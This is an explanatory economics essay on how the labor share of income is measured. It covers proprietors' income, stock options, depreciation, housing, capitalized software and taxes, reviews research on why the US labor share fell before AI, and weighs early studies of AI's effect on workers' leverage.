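The problem is likely to be worse at young technology companies, including AI developers that pay their engineers partly in shares. Zwick cites a 2019 survey in which 90 percent of Silicon Valley companies granted options. Of those, 80 percent used the incentive type, compared with 20 percent of public companies. Suppose an AI developer with value added of $10 billion pays its staff $2 billion in cash and grants them incentive options worth $3 billion. Its official labor share would be 20 percent, but counting the options would raise it to 50 percent. Someone who saw only the official figure might think the company no longer needed many people, even though it was paying heavily to keep them.

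The error can also go in the opposite direction. Ordinary stock options count as wages when employees exercise them, which may be years after they did the work. Employees tend to do this when stock prices are high. Elsby and colleagues found that a few industries, mainly technology and investment banking, accounted for about half of the rise and fall in employees' share of income between 1998 and 2003, around the dot-com boom. A boom in AI stocks could raise the measured labor share in the same way, even as firms found it easier to do without most of their workers.

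It is also unclear how much of the engineer's $90,000 is pay. The options had some value when the company granted them, and that value was part of the engineer's pay. Most of the later gain came from the rising share price, which would have benefited any outside shareholder too. If statisticians counted all such gains as pay, the labor share would rise and fall with the stock market.

### Level, trend and false alarms

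A fixed rule for splitting proprietors' income mostly changes the level of the labor share. In the invented economy, counting all of that income as pay instead of 70 percent raises each year's labor share by 3.6 points, as long as proprietors' share of total income stays the same. In the United States that share has been fairly stable since the late 1980s, so DiSalvo and York conclude that no fixed split can explain the recent trend. The choice matters more over longer periods. Karabarbounis estimates that the economy-wide labor share fell by 6.5 points between 1946 and 2022 assuming proprietors have the same labor share as everyone else, and by 9.3 points assuming they earn the same wage.

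The trend in the labor share changes when the hidden part of labor income grows, as it did with the BLS estimate of owners' pay, the spread of pass-throughs and pay in shares. Each of these seems to explain about a third of a decline, but the thirds can't be added together because they come from different series, covering nonfarm business, corporations and manufacturing. If pay in shares explained a third of the corporate decline that remained after the pass-through correction, the corporate labor share would still have fallen by about 2.3 points, instead of the original 5.0.

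Relabeling pay as profit is the clearest source of false alarms about leverage. When a consultant turns a C corporation into an S corporation, the measured labor share falls, even though the same clients need the work as much as before. Someone who relied on the official corporate figures in 2017 would have overestimated the decline in the labor share since 1978 by almost 50%.

The corrected figures are only partly reassuring, though, because the income they restore to labor belongs largely to law partners, doctors, fund managers and well-paid engineers. Even in the uncorrected figures, Elsby and colleagues found that the rising incomes of very highly paid workers, such as chief executives, were increasingly propping up the labor share. Most people could therefore lose leverage without the labor share falling, if the incomes of a small group of workers rose enough.

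Relabeling also can't easily explain the recent fall in the labor share. The pass-through correction took 39 years to reach 1.6 points, while the BLS labor share fell by more than 2 points between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Employee compensation has also fallen as a share of gross domestic income, a measure that doesn't require estimating owners' pay.

AI may make the original problem harder by allowing more people to run a business alone. Suppose AI tools let the consultant serve three times as many clients in the same 2,000 hours, raising value added from $180,000 to $540,000. BLS would still count $80,000 as pay and treat the entire increase as a return on capital. A fixed 70 percent split would count $378,000 as pay. The BLS figure understates how much clients depend on a person if they come for the consultant's own judgment, while the fixed split overstates it if anyone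 with the same software could do the job.

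## What should count in the income being divided?

A labor share also depends on the total that pay is divided by, and economists disagree about what that total should include. In the second quarter of 2026, US gross domestic income ran at about $32.2 trillion a year. DiSalvo and York break down where each dollar went.

| Part of gross domestic income | Cents per dollar |
|---|---:|
| Employees' wages and benefits | 50.4 |
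| Depreciation of buildings, equipment and software | Nearly 17 |
| Corporate profits after tax, interest and rent | Nearly 17 |
| Taxes on production and imports, minus subsidies | 7.0 |
| Proprietors' income | 6.7 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.8 |

DiSalvo and York estimate that owners of capital receive 17 to 24 cents, depending on how much of proprietors' income is counted as capital income.

Employees' pay is 50.4 percent of the whole dollar. With pay unchanged, this labor share rises to about 60 percent when depreciation is left out of the dollar, about 66 percent when production taxes are left out as well, and 68.3 percent when corporate income tax is also left out.

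### Depreciation

Depreciation is the value that buildings, machines and software lose each year as they wear out or become obsolete. Net income is gross income minus depreciation. Suppose a delivery business has value added of $100,000, pays its driver $60,000 and owns a van that loses $15,000 of its value in a year. Its gross labor share is 60 percent, and its net labor share, measured against the remaining $85,000, is 71 percent. Neither the driver nor the owner can spend the $15,000 if the business is to keep a working van.

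Rognlie (2015) argues in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* that the gross share describes how firms produce things, while the net share describes who ends up with the resources. In Rognlie's example, an industry produces most of its output with short-lived software. Capital's gross share is high, but its net share may be low because the owners have to keep paying engineers to replace the software. Rognlie prefers the net share for studying inequality, but adds that the gross share matters to an employee who has lost a job to software.

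Karabarbounis prefers the gross share for studying production, because replacing worn-out machines uses up real resources. He also points out that statisticians have to estimate depreciation, which makes net income less accurate. Suppose companies own AI chips that cost $600 billion. If statisticians assume that the chips lose their value evenly over six years, depreciation is $100 billion a year. If they assume three years, depreciation is $200 billion a year, and net income is $100 billion lower.

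The choice between net and gross income also affects the historical trend. Rognlie found that capital's average net share of corporate income in the G7 economies fell from 26.4 percent in 1950 to 17.7 percent in 1975, then recovered to 23.6 percent by 1988. Depreciation grew relative to output, partly because firms bought more software, so capital's gross share rose much more than its net share over the long run.

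AI could widen the gap between the two measures if its hardware wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. The following invented economy, with figures in billions of dollars, shows an extreme case.

| | Before an AI boom | After an AI boom |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gross income | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Wages and benefits | 600 | 600 |
| Depreciation | 150 | 350 |
| Owners' income after depreciation | 250 | 250 |
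| **Gross labor share** | **60%** | **50%** |
| **Net labor share** | **71%** | **71%** |

Workers and owners can spend as much as before, so the net share doesn't change. But the economy now produces an extra $200 billion of equipment every year to replace what has worn out. The companies that make this equipment sell it to data centers, so a smaller part of total production depends on what households buy.

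The gross share is therefore the better guide to how much production depends on people, and the net share to what people can afford. It helps to watch both. If the gross share falls while the net share holds steady, the economy is using more of its output to replace old machines. If both fall, owners are gaining relative to workers.

### Housing

A rise in rents lowers the labor share of the whole economy, since homes generate almost no wages. Rognlie found that housing accounted for the entire long-run rise in capital's net share across the G7. Housing contributed roughly 3 percentage points to that share in 1950 and nearly 10 in 2010, while all other sectors contributed no more than they had in the 1950s. In the United States, housing's contribution rose from 5.3 points in the 1950s to 8.2 in the 2000s, while that of everything else fell from 22.0 to 19.4.

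Rognlie attributes much of the increase in housing income to scarcer land and higher building costs. Much of this income is also imputed rent, which homeowners in effect pay to themselves. Karabarbounis doesn't think that broad ownership is a reason to leave housing out, since workers can also receive dividends and interest. A simpler reason to exclude housing from a measure of leverage is that a rise in the rental value of homes is almost no evidence of whether employers still need their workers.

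Housing can't explain the latest lows in the US labor share, because the BLS headline series leaves out owner-occupied homes. In DiSalvo and York's breakdown, imputed rent is only 3.6 cents of each dollar of gross income. Removing it would raise the labor share from 50.4 to 52.3 percent.

Housing matters more for comparisons between countries, even when they use the corporate labor share, as Karabarbounis recommends. *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* (Gutiérrez and Piton, 2020) found that countries define the corporate sector differently. Homes make up 1 percent of the US corporate sector's fixed assets, compared with 16 percent in the European Union and 30 percent in France, where the sector includes social housing organizations. Many European countries also include some self-employed people's businesses in the sector without counting any of the owners' income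 as pay.

Gutiérrez and Piton excluded real estate, farming and sectors such as health, education and public administration, and estimated the missing pay of the self-employed. The resulting labor shares changed as follows between 1970 and 2015 (2014 for Canada).

| Country or group | Change in labor share, percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Canada | −12.1 |
| United States | −7.4 |
| France | −1.8 |
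| Germany | +2.5 |
| Italy | +3.3 |
| Japan | +4.4 |
| United Kingdom | +5.2 |
| Advanced economies except the United States | +0.4 |

The starting year affects these results. Labor shares in many of these countries rose in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s, so a study that begins in 1975 or 1980 finds a larger decline. Karabarbounis still finds declines in 13 of the world's 16 largest economies, and considers it unlikely that so many countries had the same measurement problem. However, his international figures cover whole economies, so they include housing.

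If Gutiérrez and Piton are right, an effect of AI on the labor share might be easier to detect in Europe or Japan than in the United States, where a new decline would be more likely to be the continuation of an old one.

### Software and research

The US national accounts once treated software as a running cost, like electricity. The BEA began counting it as investment in 1999. In 2013 it did the same for research and development and for original works such as films and books. It also revised the figures for earlier years.

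Suppose a firm has value added of $100 million and pays $60 million in wages, including $10 million to programmers who write software for the firm's own use. If the accounts treat the software as an investment worth $10 million, the firm's value added rises to $110 million. The BEA assigns the extra $10 million to the firm's owners, so the labor share drops from 60 to 54.5 percent even though the firm still employs the same people at the same pay.

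In *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020) attribute the whole decline of the US labor share over 90 years to the change in accounting. According to a 2019 draft by Koh and colleagues, employees' share of private industry's value added fell from 51.1 percent in 1947 to 49.8 percent in 2017 under the current rules, but would have risen from 51.5 to 52.3 percent under the old ones. The gap between the two measures widened because investment in software, research and original works grew from 1 to 5 percent of value added.

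Koh and colleagues also dispute the assumption that all of the added income belongs to owners. Wages make up about 59 percent of spending on research and development, and employees who create software or do research often receive company shares. If 59 percent of the added income counted as pay for work, the long-run decline would again disappear, but the true percentage is unknown. Karabarbounis defends the BEA's approach. He argues that if a business owns software that will earn money in later years, the income from it is capital income.

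Barkai (2021), in *The Decline of the Labor Share is not Explained by the Capitalization*, objects that Koh and colleagues fitted a single straight line to the period since 1929. The labor share was mostly stable for decades and began to fall in the early 1980s. The decline since then appears under either accounting rule. But this objection can't fully explain the disagreement, because Koh and colleagues also tested the corporate sector from 1975 to 2010 and found no significant decline under the old rule.

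Using net income, which excludes depreciation, is one way around the problem. Barkai, Nallareddy and Ogneva (2025) found in *Capitalization of Intellectual Property Products Does Not Explain the Decline* that depreciation almost entirely offsets the growth of this kind of investment. Similarly, in Koh and colleagues' data, businesses invested $829 billion in software, research and original works in 2017, while their existing stock lost $714 billion in value. Switching between the old and new accounting rules changes the gross labor share for that year by 2.5 percentage points, but the net share by only about 0.5 points.

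Barkai and colleagues find that the net labor share has also fallen in recent decades. The accounting change exaggerates the long-run decline in the gross share but is a poor explanation for the more recent decline in the net share. The exaggeration could grow if firms spend more on building AI models and statisticians count the models as software or research. The accounts would then add the cost of building them to owners' income, even though much of that money went to engineers.

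### Taxes and the dispute of 2026

Taxes on production and imports include sales taxes, property taxes and tariffs. A rise in these taxes lowers any labor share based on gross domestic income. Suppose employees earn $500 billion in a $1,000 billion economy, and a new tariff raises prices enough to bring in $10 billion. If nothing else changes, total income rises to $1,010 billion and the labor share drops from 50 to 49.5 percent, even though employers need their workers just as much as before.

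DiSalvo and York criticize commentators who in effect treat such revenue as capital income. They are right about the accounting, but these taxes explain little of the recent fall in the labor share. Production taxes minus subsidies were 6.8 percent of gross national income in 2019, in Karabarbounis's figures, and 7.0 percent of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026. An increase of that size would lower the labor share by about a tenth of a percentage point.

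A larger disagreement is about how unusual today's labor share is. DiSalvo and York remove depreciation, production taxes and corporate income tax from income and get a labor share of 68.3 percent. The same measure was about 69 percent in the late 1940s and 75 percent in the 1970s, so they conclude that the labor share is within its historical range. Justin Wolfers, writing in Platypus Economics, removes only depreciation and gets 64.3 percent, which he considers historically low.

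Both analyses deduct about 16 or 17 percent of gross income for depreciation, so the deduction doesn't explain the gap between them. For the whole economy, it gives a labor share of about 60 percent. DiSalvo and York also leave out taxes, which raises the share by 8 percentage points, to about 68 percent. Wolfers instead looks at income generated by businesses, of which workers receive 54 percent before depreciation, close to the BLS headline figure. After depreciation, Wolfers's share is about 64 percent. It is about 4 points higher than the whole-economy share because the measure has narrower coverage and a different estimate of pay for the self-employed. That leaves a difference of 4 points between the two analyses.

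DiSalvo and York's measure compares employees' pay before income tax with profits after corporate tax, which is a drawback for judging the trend. If Congress cut the corporate tax rate, their labor share would fall even if every firm paid the same wages and earned the same profit before tax. Leaving corporate tax in the total gives a labor share of about 66 percent.

The comparison with the 1940s is also weaker than it looks. Proprietors' income was about 18 percent of net income then and 9.1 percent in 2026, largely because there were more farmers in the 1940s. DiSalvo and York's 69 percent includes none of the pay those farmers earned for their own work. If proprietors' income is left out of the total in every period, the labor share falls from about 84 percent in the late 1940s to 81 percent in 2000 and 75 percent in 2026.

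Income that clearly belongs to capital has also risen, from about 13 percent of net income in the late 1940s to 17 percent in 2000 and 22.6 percent in 2026. DiSalvo and York acknowledge this but point out that the largest jump came in 2020 and 2021, before companies released today's AI tools.

The more recent fall in the labor share also appears after deducting depreciation and production taxes. With those removed, Karabarbounis's figures give a labor share of about 68 percent for 2019, and DiSalvo and York's give about 66 percent for 2026. The gross share fell by a similar amount, from 52.6 to 50.4 percent. DiSalvo and York are right that capital doesn't receive half of US income, but the evidence better supports Wolfers's claim that workers' share is low by historical standards.

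A different criticism comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) argues that a smaller wage share doesn't necessarily mean larger payments to shareholders. The growth rates below cover the first quarter of 2015 to the first quarter of 2026.

| Type of income | Growth |
|---|---:|
| Dividends and interest | 52% |
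| Wages and salaries | 68% |
| Taxes on production and imports | 87% |
| Rental income | 92% |
| Corporate profits after tax | 113% |
| Profits that companies kept | 168% |

Long concludes that most of the growth in profits stayed inside companies, where it could pay for investment and research. But money a company keeps still belongs to its shareholders, who can benefit later through higher dividends or a higher share price.

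Karabarbounis uses an example to explain why economists shouldn't remove reinvested profits from the total. An economy produces $100 of output, pays workers $60, pays shareholders $20 in dividends and invests the other $20. Leaving out investment raises the labor share from 60 to 75 percent. If companies then paid $30 in dividends and invested $10, the share measured without investment would fall to 67 percent, although workers would be producing and earning the same amount.

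Long's distinction helps us work out who can spend the money today. It is less reassuring about leverage, because a company can use the profits it keeps to buy machines that replace its workers.

### Income that wages and capital costs don't explain

Even an accurate labor share doesn't explain what owners receive the rest of the income for. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018), in *Accounting for Factorless Income*, compared the value added of the US private sector with what it paid workers and what its capital should have cost. They call the difference factorless income:

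factorless income = value added − pay − cost of using capital

Ignoring taxes and changes in asset prices, the yearly cost of using capital is its value multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the depreciation rate. Suppose a firm has value added of $100 million, pays its workers $58 million and owns capital worth $200 million that depreciates by 6 percent a year. At an interest rate of 2 percent, its capital costs $16 million a year, leaving $26 million of factorless income. At 7 percent, the capital costs $26 million and factorless income falls to $16 million.

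One explanation is that firms face little competition and can charge more than their costs. Karabarbounis and Neiman are skeptical because profits would then have to move in the opposite direction from interest rates. Profits calculated this way rose after the early 1980s but remained lower than in the 1960s and 1970s.

Firms may also own valuable things that statisticians don't count, such as brands and ways of organizing work. This uncounted capital could account for factorless income in recent decades. To account for it before 1970, though, uncounted capital would have to make up nearly 60 percent of the entire capital stock, which Karabarbounis and Neiman find less plausible.

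Karabarbounis and Neiman think the most promising explanation for factorless income is that capital costs firms more than government bond rates suggest, perhaps because investors want to be paid for risk. The cost of capital needed to eliminate factorless income stays between about 5 and 10 percent, and this explanation implies steadier technological progress than the others do. But they can't say why the gap between this cost and bond rates changes over time.

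These explanations don't change the labor share itself, but they affect what a decline means for leverage. Suppose a company's profits rise sharply after it adopts AI. If they rose because the company drove out its competitors and raised prices, it may need its workers as much as ever. If the extra income comes from an AI system that the accounts don't count as capital, the company may need its workers less. The labor share could fall by the same amount either way.

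### How AI services enter the accounts

When a firm buys AI services from another company, part of its value added moves to the supplier. For example, suppose a firm has value added of $200 million and a wage bill of $120 million. It replaces $60 million of wages with $20 million of AI services and keeps the same sales. The AI supplier buys $5 million of electricity from a third company, and all three companies are in the same country. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars and leaves out taxes and depreciation.

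| | Firm before AI | Firm after AI | AI supplier | Electricity company | All three after AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Value added | 200 | 180 | 15 | 5 | 200 |
| Wages and benefits | 120 | 60 | 5 | 1 | 66 |
| Owners' income | 80 | 120 | 10 | 4 | 134 |
| **Labor share** | **60%** | **33%** | **33%** | **20%** | **33%** |

The $20 million missing from the firm's value added appears in the accounts of the AI supplier and the electricity company, so total value added is still $200 million. The combined labor share falls from 60 to 33 percent, although it would recover somewhat if the displaced workers found other jobs. If the AI supplier were abroad, its service would count as an import and domestic value added would fall to $180 million.

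The firm's own accounts would look the same if it had paid the $20 million to a company that does the work with people. If that company spent all the money on wages, the two businesses together would have a labor share of 40 percent, but the firm's share would still be 33 percent. A sharp drop in one firm's labor share can therefore result from either outsourcing or AI.

Competition can also hide part of the change. If rivals adopt the same AI and force the firm to cut its prices, so that customers pay $40 million less in total, its value added falls to $140 million and its labor share is 43 percent. The firm has replaced just as many workers as it would have without the price cuts, but its customers receive much of the saving.

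The example also shows why there is no official "AI share of GDP" of the kind Kulveit and colleagues propose. The AI share could mean the $20 million of sales, the $15 million of value added at the AI supplier or the $10 million that the supplier's owners receive. It could also include the extra $40 million earned by the owners of the firm that uses the AI. The national accounts divide production by industry and income by type, and AI contributes to several industries and several types of income.

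Statisticians could compile a separate account for AI, as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis has done for research and development. They would have to decide which amounts to count, and avoid counting the same chips again in the price of an AI service. They would also need a way to value AI that firms build only for their own use.

Current methods for valuing in-house software could understate investment in it if AI makes programmers more productive. As Koh and colleagues explain, the BEA estimates the labor cost from the number and pay of programmers and systems analysts, assuming that they spend about half their time developing software. If AI enabled 10 programmers to write what 30 had written before, at the same pay per person, the labor cost estimate would fall by two-thirds even though the firm had produced just as much software.

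## Why was the labor share falling before AI spread?

Most of the fall in the US labor share came before companies had AI tools that could do much of their employees' work. In June 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wrote in Liberty Street Economics that the share was 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. The earlier level was therefore about 55 percent, so roughly three quarters of the fall from 63 to 52.7 percent happened before 2020. Using the labor share as a warning sign for AI requires knowing what was already pushing it down, and whether workers were losing leverage as a result.

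Karabarbounis fits most of the proposed causes into one formula for the labor share of a firm that has some power over its prices and wages:

labor share = (1 ÷ μθ) × (1 − α^σ × (A ÷ μR)^(σ−1))

Here R is the yearly cost of a unit of capital, A is the productivity of capital, and α grows as machines take over more tasks. The markup μ is the firm's price divided by the cost of making one more unit, and θ is the revenue one more worker brings in divided by the wage. The elasticity of substitution is σ. The labor share normally falls when α, μ or θ rises, but a lower cost of capital reduces the share only if σ is greater than one.

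### Cheaper machines and automated tasks

In a 2014 study of many countries, Karabarbounis and Neiman found that labor shares fell more where capital goods, such as computers and machinery, had become cheaper relative to other goods. They attributed about half of the global decline to a roughly 25 percent fall in that relative price, according to *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, a research review by Grossman and Oberfield (2022).

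When capital gets cheaper, firms buy more machines but pay less for each one, so the labor share can fall or rise. Suppose a firm spends $60 on workers for every $40 on capital, and capital becomes 25 percent cheaper relative to labor. With the elasticity of substitution of 1.25 that Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated, the labor share falls from 60 to about 58 percent. With an elasticity of 0.7, it rises to about 62 percent.

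The main objection to this account is that many other studies put the elasticity below one. Karabarbounis replies that studies of individual firms underestimate the elasticity for the whole economy, since production can also move to firms that use more capital. Another objection is that the labor share stayed stable between the 1950s and the 1970s, when capital goods were also getting cheaper, though more slowly.

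The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer an explanation that works for any elasticity. They treat production as a list of tasks, some of which only people can do. When a machine becomes able to do one of those tasks, firms need people for fewer tasks and the labor share falls. New technology can also create tasks for people, which raises the labor share.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that wages and employment fell in US areas more exposed to industrial robots, relative to other areas. They had no local data on labor shares. Dauth and colleagues (2021) had such data for Germany and found that the labor share fell in more exposed areas relative to others, although total employment did not.

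Grossman and Oberfield warn that comparisons like these can't measure the effect on a whole country. Suppose robots directly lower the labor share in one town by 4 points, but also make the country richer and raise wages everywhere, which lifts the share in every town by 2 points. The share then falls by 2 points in the town with robots and rises by 2 points in a similar town without them. A researcher comparing the towns finds a 4-point gap, even though the national labor share hasn't changed.

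If cheaper machines or automation caused part of the national decline, that part probably reflects a real loss of leverage, because employers can now produce more without the people they once needed.

### Large firms that need less labor

The labor share can also fall because firms that use little labor grow faster than others. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that the labor share fell more in industries where a few firms had gained a larger share of sales. Productivity also grew faster in those industries. According to Platypus Economics, Hubmer and Restrepo reach a similar conclusion about manufacturing and retail. In their account, large firms can afford expensive automation, which helps them take business from smaller rivals.

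The invented restaurant industry below consists of local restaurants and one chain. Its labor share falls from 64 to 58 percent in three different ways.

| | At the start | The chain grows | Everyone uses less labor | The chain grows and automates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Local restaurants' part of value added | 80% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Chain's part of value added | 20% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Local restaurants' labor share | 70% | 70% | 64% | 70% |
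| Chain's labor share | 40% | 40% | 34% | 30% |
| **Industry's labor share** | **64%** | **58%** | **58%** | **58%** |

Economists separate these cases by splitting the total change into parts:

change in labor share = change within firms + shift between firms + combined effect

The change within firms is how much the labor share would have changed if every firm had kept its original size, and the shift between firms is how much it would have changed if every firm had kept its original labor share. The combined effect is negative when the firms that grow also have falling labor shares. In the last column, the three parts are −2, −3 and −1 points.

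Kehrig and Vincent (2021) applied this method to US manufacturing plants from 1967 to 2012. Grossman and Oberfield report that the median plant's labor share rose over this period, and that the combined effect accounted for the entire decline in the sector's overall labor share. Plants with low labor shares took over more of the production, and their labor shares fell further as they grew. An explanation in which large firms grow but no firm changes how it produces therefore seems too simple, at least for manufacturing.

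In the restaurant example, the chain can grow even if every restaurant still needs as many people as before. Local cooks and servers lose their jobs, which leaves fewer workers, but the chain's employees may each gain leverage. The chain produces $2.50 of value added per dollar of pay, compared with $1.43 at a local restaurant, so a strike at the chain would stop more production per dollar of lost wages.

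Industry-level statistics are too coarse to separate these cases. Karabarbounis compared 20 US industries between 1987 and 2021 and found that the labor share fell in 16 of them, with a drop of about 12 percentage points in manufacturing. Changes within industries explained roughly 100 percent of the national decline. This rules out a simple shift toward industries that use less labor, but a chain displacing local restaurants would also count as a change within an industry.

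### Higher markups

A firm can reduce its labor share just by charging more. Suppose it spends $60 on labor and $30 on capital to make goods that it sells for $100. If a competitor closes and the firm can sell the same goods for $110, its labor share drops from 60 to 54.5 percent, even though it employs the same people at the same pay.

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) estimated that the average US markup rose from 21 percent above cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. Other researchers found a much smaller rise after including marketing and management in firms' costs. Karabarbounis thinks markups have risen, but considers the 2020 paper's estimate implausibly large.

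Market power is also hard to separate from technology. If new software mostly helps large firms, they can drive out competitors and then raise prices. Grossman and Oberfield write that both might well be responsible for the fall in the labor share.

The distinction matters for wages, however. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that a lower labor share would raise average pay, but this assumes that firms compete. If market power causes the decline, the paper adds, wages should fall because there is no productivity gain to raise them.

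### Offshoring and weaker unions

Companies can also replace their workers with people in other countries. Elsby and colleagues found that the labor share fell more in US industries where competition from imports grew faster between 1993 and 2010. But Autor, Dorn and colleagues did not find larger declines in the manufacturing industries where imports from China grew most.

Karabarbounis objects that if trade had mainly moved labor-intensive production from rich countries to poorer ones, the labor share should have risen in the poorer ones. It fell in many of those too, including China, India and Mexico.

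The possibility of offshoring can reduce pay even when no job moves. As Justin Wolfers explains in Platypus Economics, workers may not ask for a raise if their employer can credibly threaten to move the factory abroad. Import statistics would not measure this loss of leverage.

Unions gave workers a way to resist such threats, but membership fell from about a third of private-sector workers in the 1950s to 6 percent in 2019. Stansbury and Summers (2020) argue that this and other losses of worker power explain much of the change in pay and profits. They found that the labor share was higher in states and industries where workers earned more than similar workers elsewhere, a premium they treat as a sign of bargaining power.

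One objection to the union decline explanation is that the labor share also fell where collective bargaining stayed strong, such as in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia. Union decline may also be partly a result of automation and offshoring, which can both weaken unions.

In their simplest forms, the union and cheaper-capital explanations can't both be right. If a union raises wages and employers respond by hiring fewer people, the labor share rises only when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below one, while cheaper capital lowers the labor share only when that elasticity is above one. Unions could still affect the labor share in another way, for example by keeping employers from installing labor-saving machines.

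### The same labor share with different leverage

A firm that employs 1,000 people at $60,000 each and has value added of $100 million has a labor share of 60 percent. That share can fall to 48 percent because the firm automates a fifth of its work, raises its prices, or cuts pay after its union collapses.

| | At the start | Automation | Higher prices | Lower pay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Workers | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
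| Pay per worker | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $48,000 |
| Value added | $100 million | $100 million | $125 million | $100 million |
| **Labor share** | **60%** | **48%** | **48%** | **48%** |
| **Owners' loss from a one-day strike** | **$160,000** | **$128,000** | **$260,000** | **$208,000** |

The last row assumes 250 working days a year and that the new machines can keep producing a fifth of the output without any staff. It subtracts the wages that the owners save during the strike.

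Of the three changes, only automation makes a strike less costly for the owners. Higher prices and the pay cut both make it more costly because the owners have more profit to lose. After the pay cut, however, workers without a union may be unable to organize a strike. The firm still depends on these workers, so a new union or a change in labor law could restore their influence, which would be much harder if the firm could run without them.

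### Why the explanations add up to too much

Grossman and Oberfield calculate that the published explanations together account for three or four times the actual decline. Glover and Short, for example, attribute 59 percent of the US decline since 1980 to an aging workforce, arguing that older workers have less bargaining power because they change jobs less often. Barkai attributes most of the decline to the growing dominance of large firms, while De Loecker and colleagues conclude that higher markups can explain the decline. These three estimates alone add up to more than twice the decline.

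Part of the reason is that researchers often study different stages of the same process. Suppose cheaper computers lower the labor share by 4 points, and 2 of those points come from helping large firms grow. A study of computers would report 4 points and a study of large firms would report 2, so adding them gives 6 and counts 2 points twice. Researchers looking for the cause of a decline may also ignore forces that pushed the labor share up. And as the example of the two towns shows, differences between places or industries don't necessarily add up to a national change.

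Karabarbounis considers technology the most plausible root cause of the decline, partly because labor shares fell in so many countries, but acknowledges that economists disagree. Because of this disagreement, we can't say with confidence how much of the decline before AI was a loss of leverage.

It also makes the decline hard to forecast. In 2022, Grossman and Oberfield thought a continuing fall was unlikely because the labor share had long been stable and some forces might restore it, such as people staying in school longer when skills become more valuable. The US share has since reached record lows, though such forces could take many years to work.

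### The fall since the pandemic

The New York Fed economists compared the latest decline in the labor share with earlier ones. They found that the share rose sharply at the start of the pandemic, then fell modestly and leveled off. This resembles the pattern around recessions before 2000, after which the share eventually rose again. The share fell more steeply after the 2001 and 2008 recessions and never recovered much.

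Liberty Street Economics also divided the economy into 14 sectors and compared wages, without benefits, to each sector's value added. Changes within sectors explained essentially all of the decline in the labor share between 2019 and 2024, as they had in 1999–2004 and 2007–2012. The analysis finds little evidence that the labor share will behave differently than it did in the past.

The size of the decline also fits the earlier trend. In Karabarbounis's data, the measure closest to the BLS headline series fell by 2.3 points per decade between 1996 and 2022. Six years at that rate gives a drop of about 1.4 points, close to the 1.6 points in the New York Fed study. By the third quarter of 2026, the share was perhaps a point below this trend, but two unusual quarters could produce that gap.

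These results suggest that AI isn't needed to explain the decline up to early 2026, but they don't show that AI had no effect. The study did not measure AI use, and its breakdown by sector ends in 2024, before many companies had adopted AI agents. If law firms replaced junior staff with AI, the effect would appear as a change within a sector, as the effects of older kinds of automation did. The decline's resemblance to earlier ones is also weak evidence about its cause, since economists still disagree about what caused those.

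In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, similarly attributes recent productivity gains to a decade of older automation, cautious hiring and capital spending. He thinks the labor share could fall below 50 percent, and expects it to keep falling if a few firms keep most of the gains.

### What would count as an AI effect

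To attribute a decline in the labor share to AI, researchers would have to show that it began after firms started using AI and was larger in industries where AI does more of the work. They would also need evidence that the labor share in those industries had previously followed the same trend as in other industries. Two recent studies of US industries attempt this comparison.

Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, conclude that AI has lowered the labor share. They used records covering nearly all US employers from 2017 to 2024, and estimated each industry's exposure to AI in each state from the jobs people held there before the pandemic. They report in ProMarket that an increase in exposure of one standard deviation, roughly the typical difference between industries, raised output by about 10 percent and total wages by 4.8 percent. Workers received about 29 cents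 of each additional dollar of output.

The article says that this lowered the labor share by 5 percentage points, but its growth rates imply a fall of about 3 points, from 60 percent of output to about 57 percent, if wages start at 60 percent. The working paper's abstract gives the increase in output as 7 percent. If wages grew by the same 4.8 percent, the labor share would then fall by little more than 1 point.

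The timing is also a problem. Makridis and Johnston find that the effects began in 2021 and credit early business tools such as the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. But only 4.8 percent of US companies reported using AI that year, according to survey data in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026). Large firms may have used it more, but a gain of 7 to 10 percent is still surprisingly big for tools that had barely spread. The same industries may have grown for other reasons, such as the pandemic boom in online services.

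Highfill and Samuels compared the industries that used AI most in 2022, including information and professional services, with all others. In 2022 and 2023, labor contributed 0.76 percentage points less to annual output growth in the heavy users than expected from their earlier path and the other industries' growth. When they instead chose the heavy users by AI use in 2018, the estimate still suggested reduced use of labor, but the apparent productivity gain from the first comparison was no longer statistically significant.

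This is evidence that those industries used less labor, which is more relevant to leverage than pay alone. It doesn't directly measure the labor share, though, because higher hourly pay could offset fewer hours. Highfill and Samuels call their results preliminary, and two years of data are too few to separate the effects of AI from those of other events, such as the rise in interest rates.

Studies of occupations are more recent but disagree about pay. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), whose updated results run to mid-2026, compares occupations by how much their exposure to AI grew as the models improved. Occupations whose exposure grew by one standard deviation more had about 2 percent more growth in real hourly pay over three years, and no clear difference in employment. The same comparison for the years before ChatGPT found no significant differences, so an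 older trend is less likely to explain the result.

By contrast, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure went with a 4.9 percent fall in wages, also with no detectable change in employment. Even if researchers settled this disagreement, they would still need to know how much the workers' output was worth to calculate an effect on the labor share.

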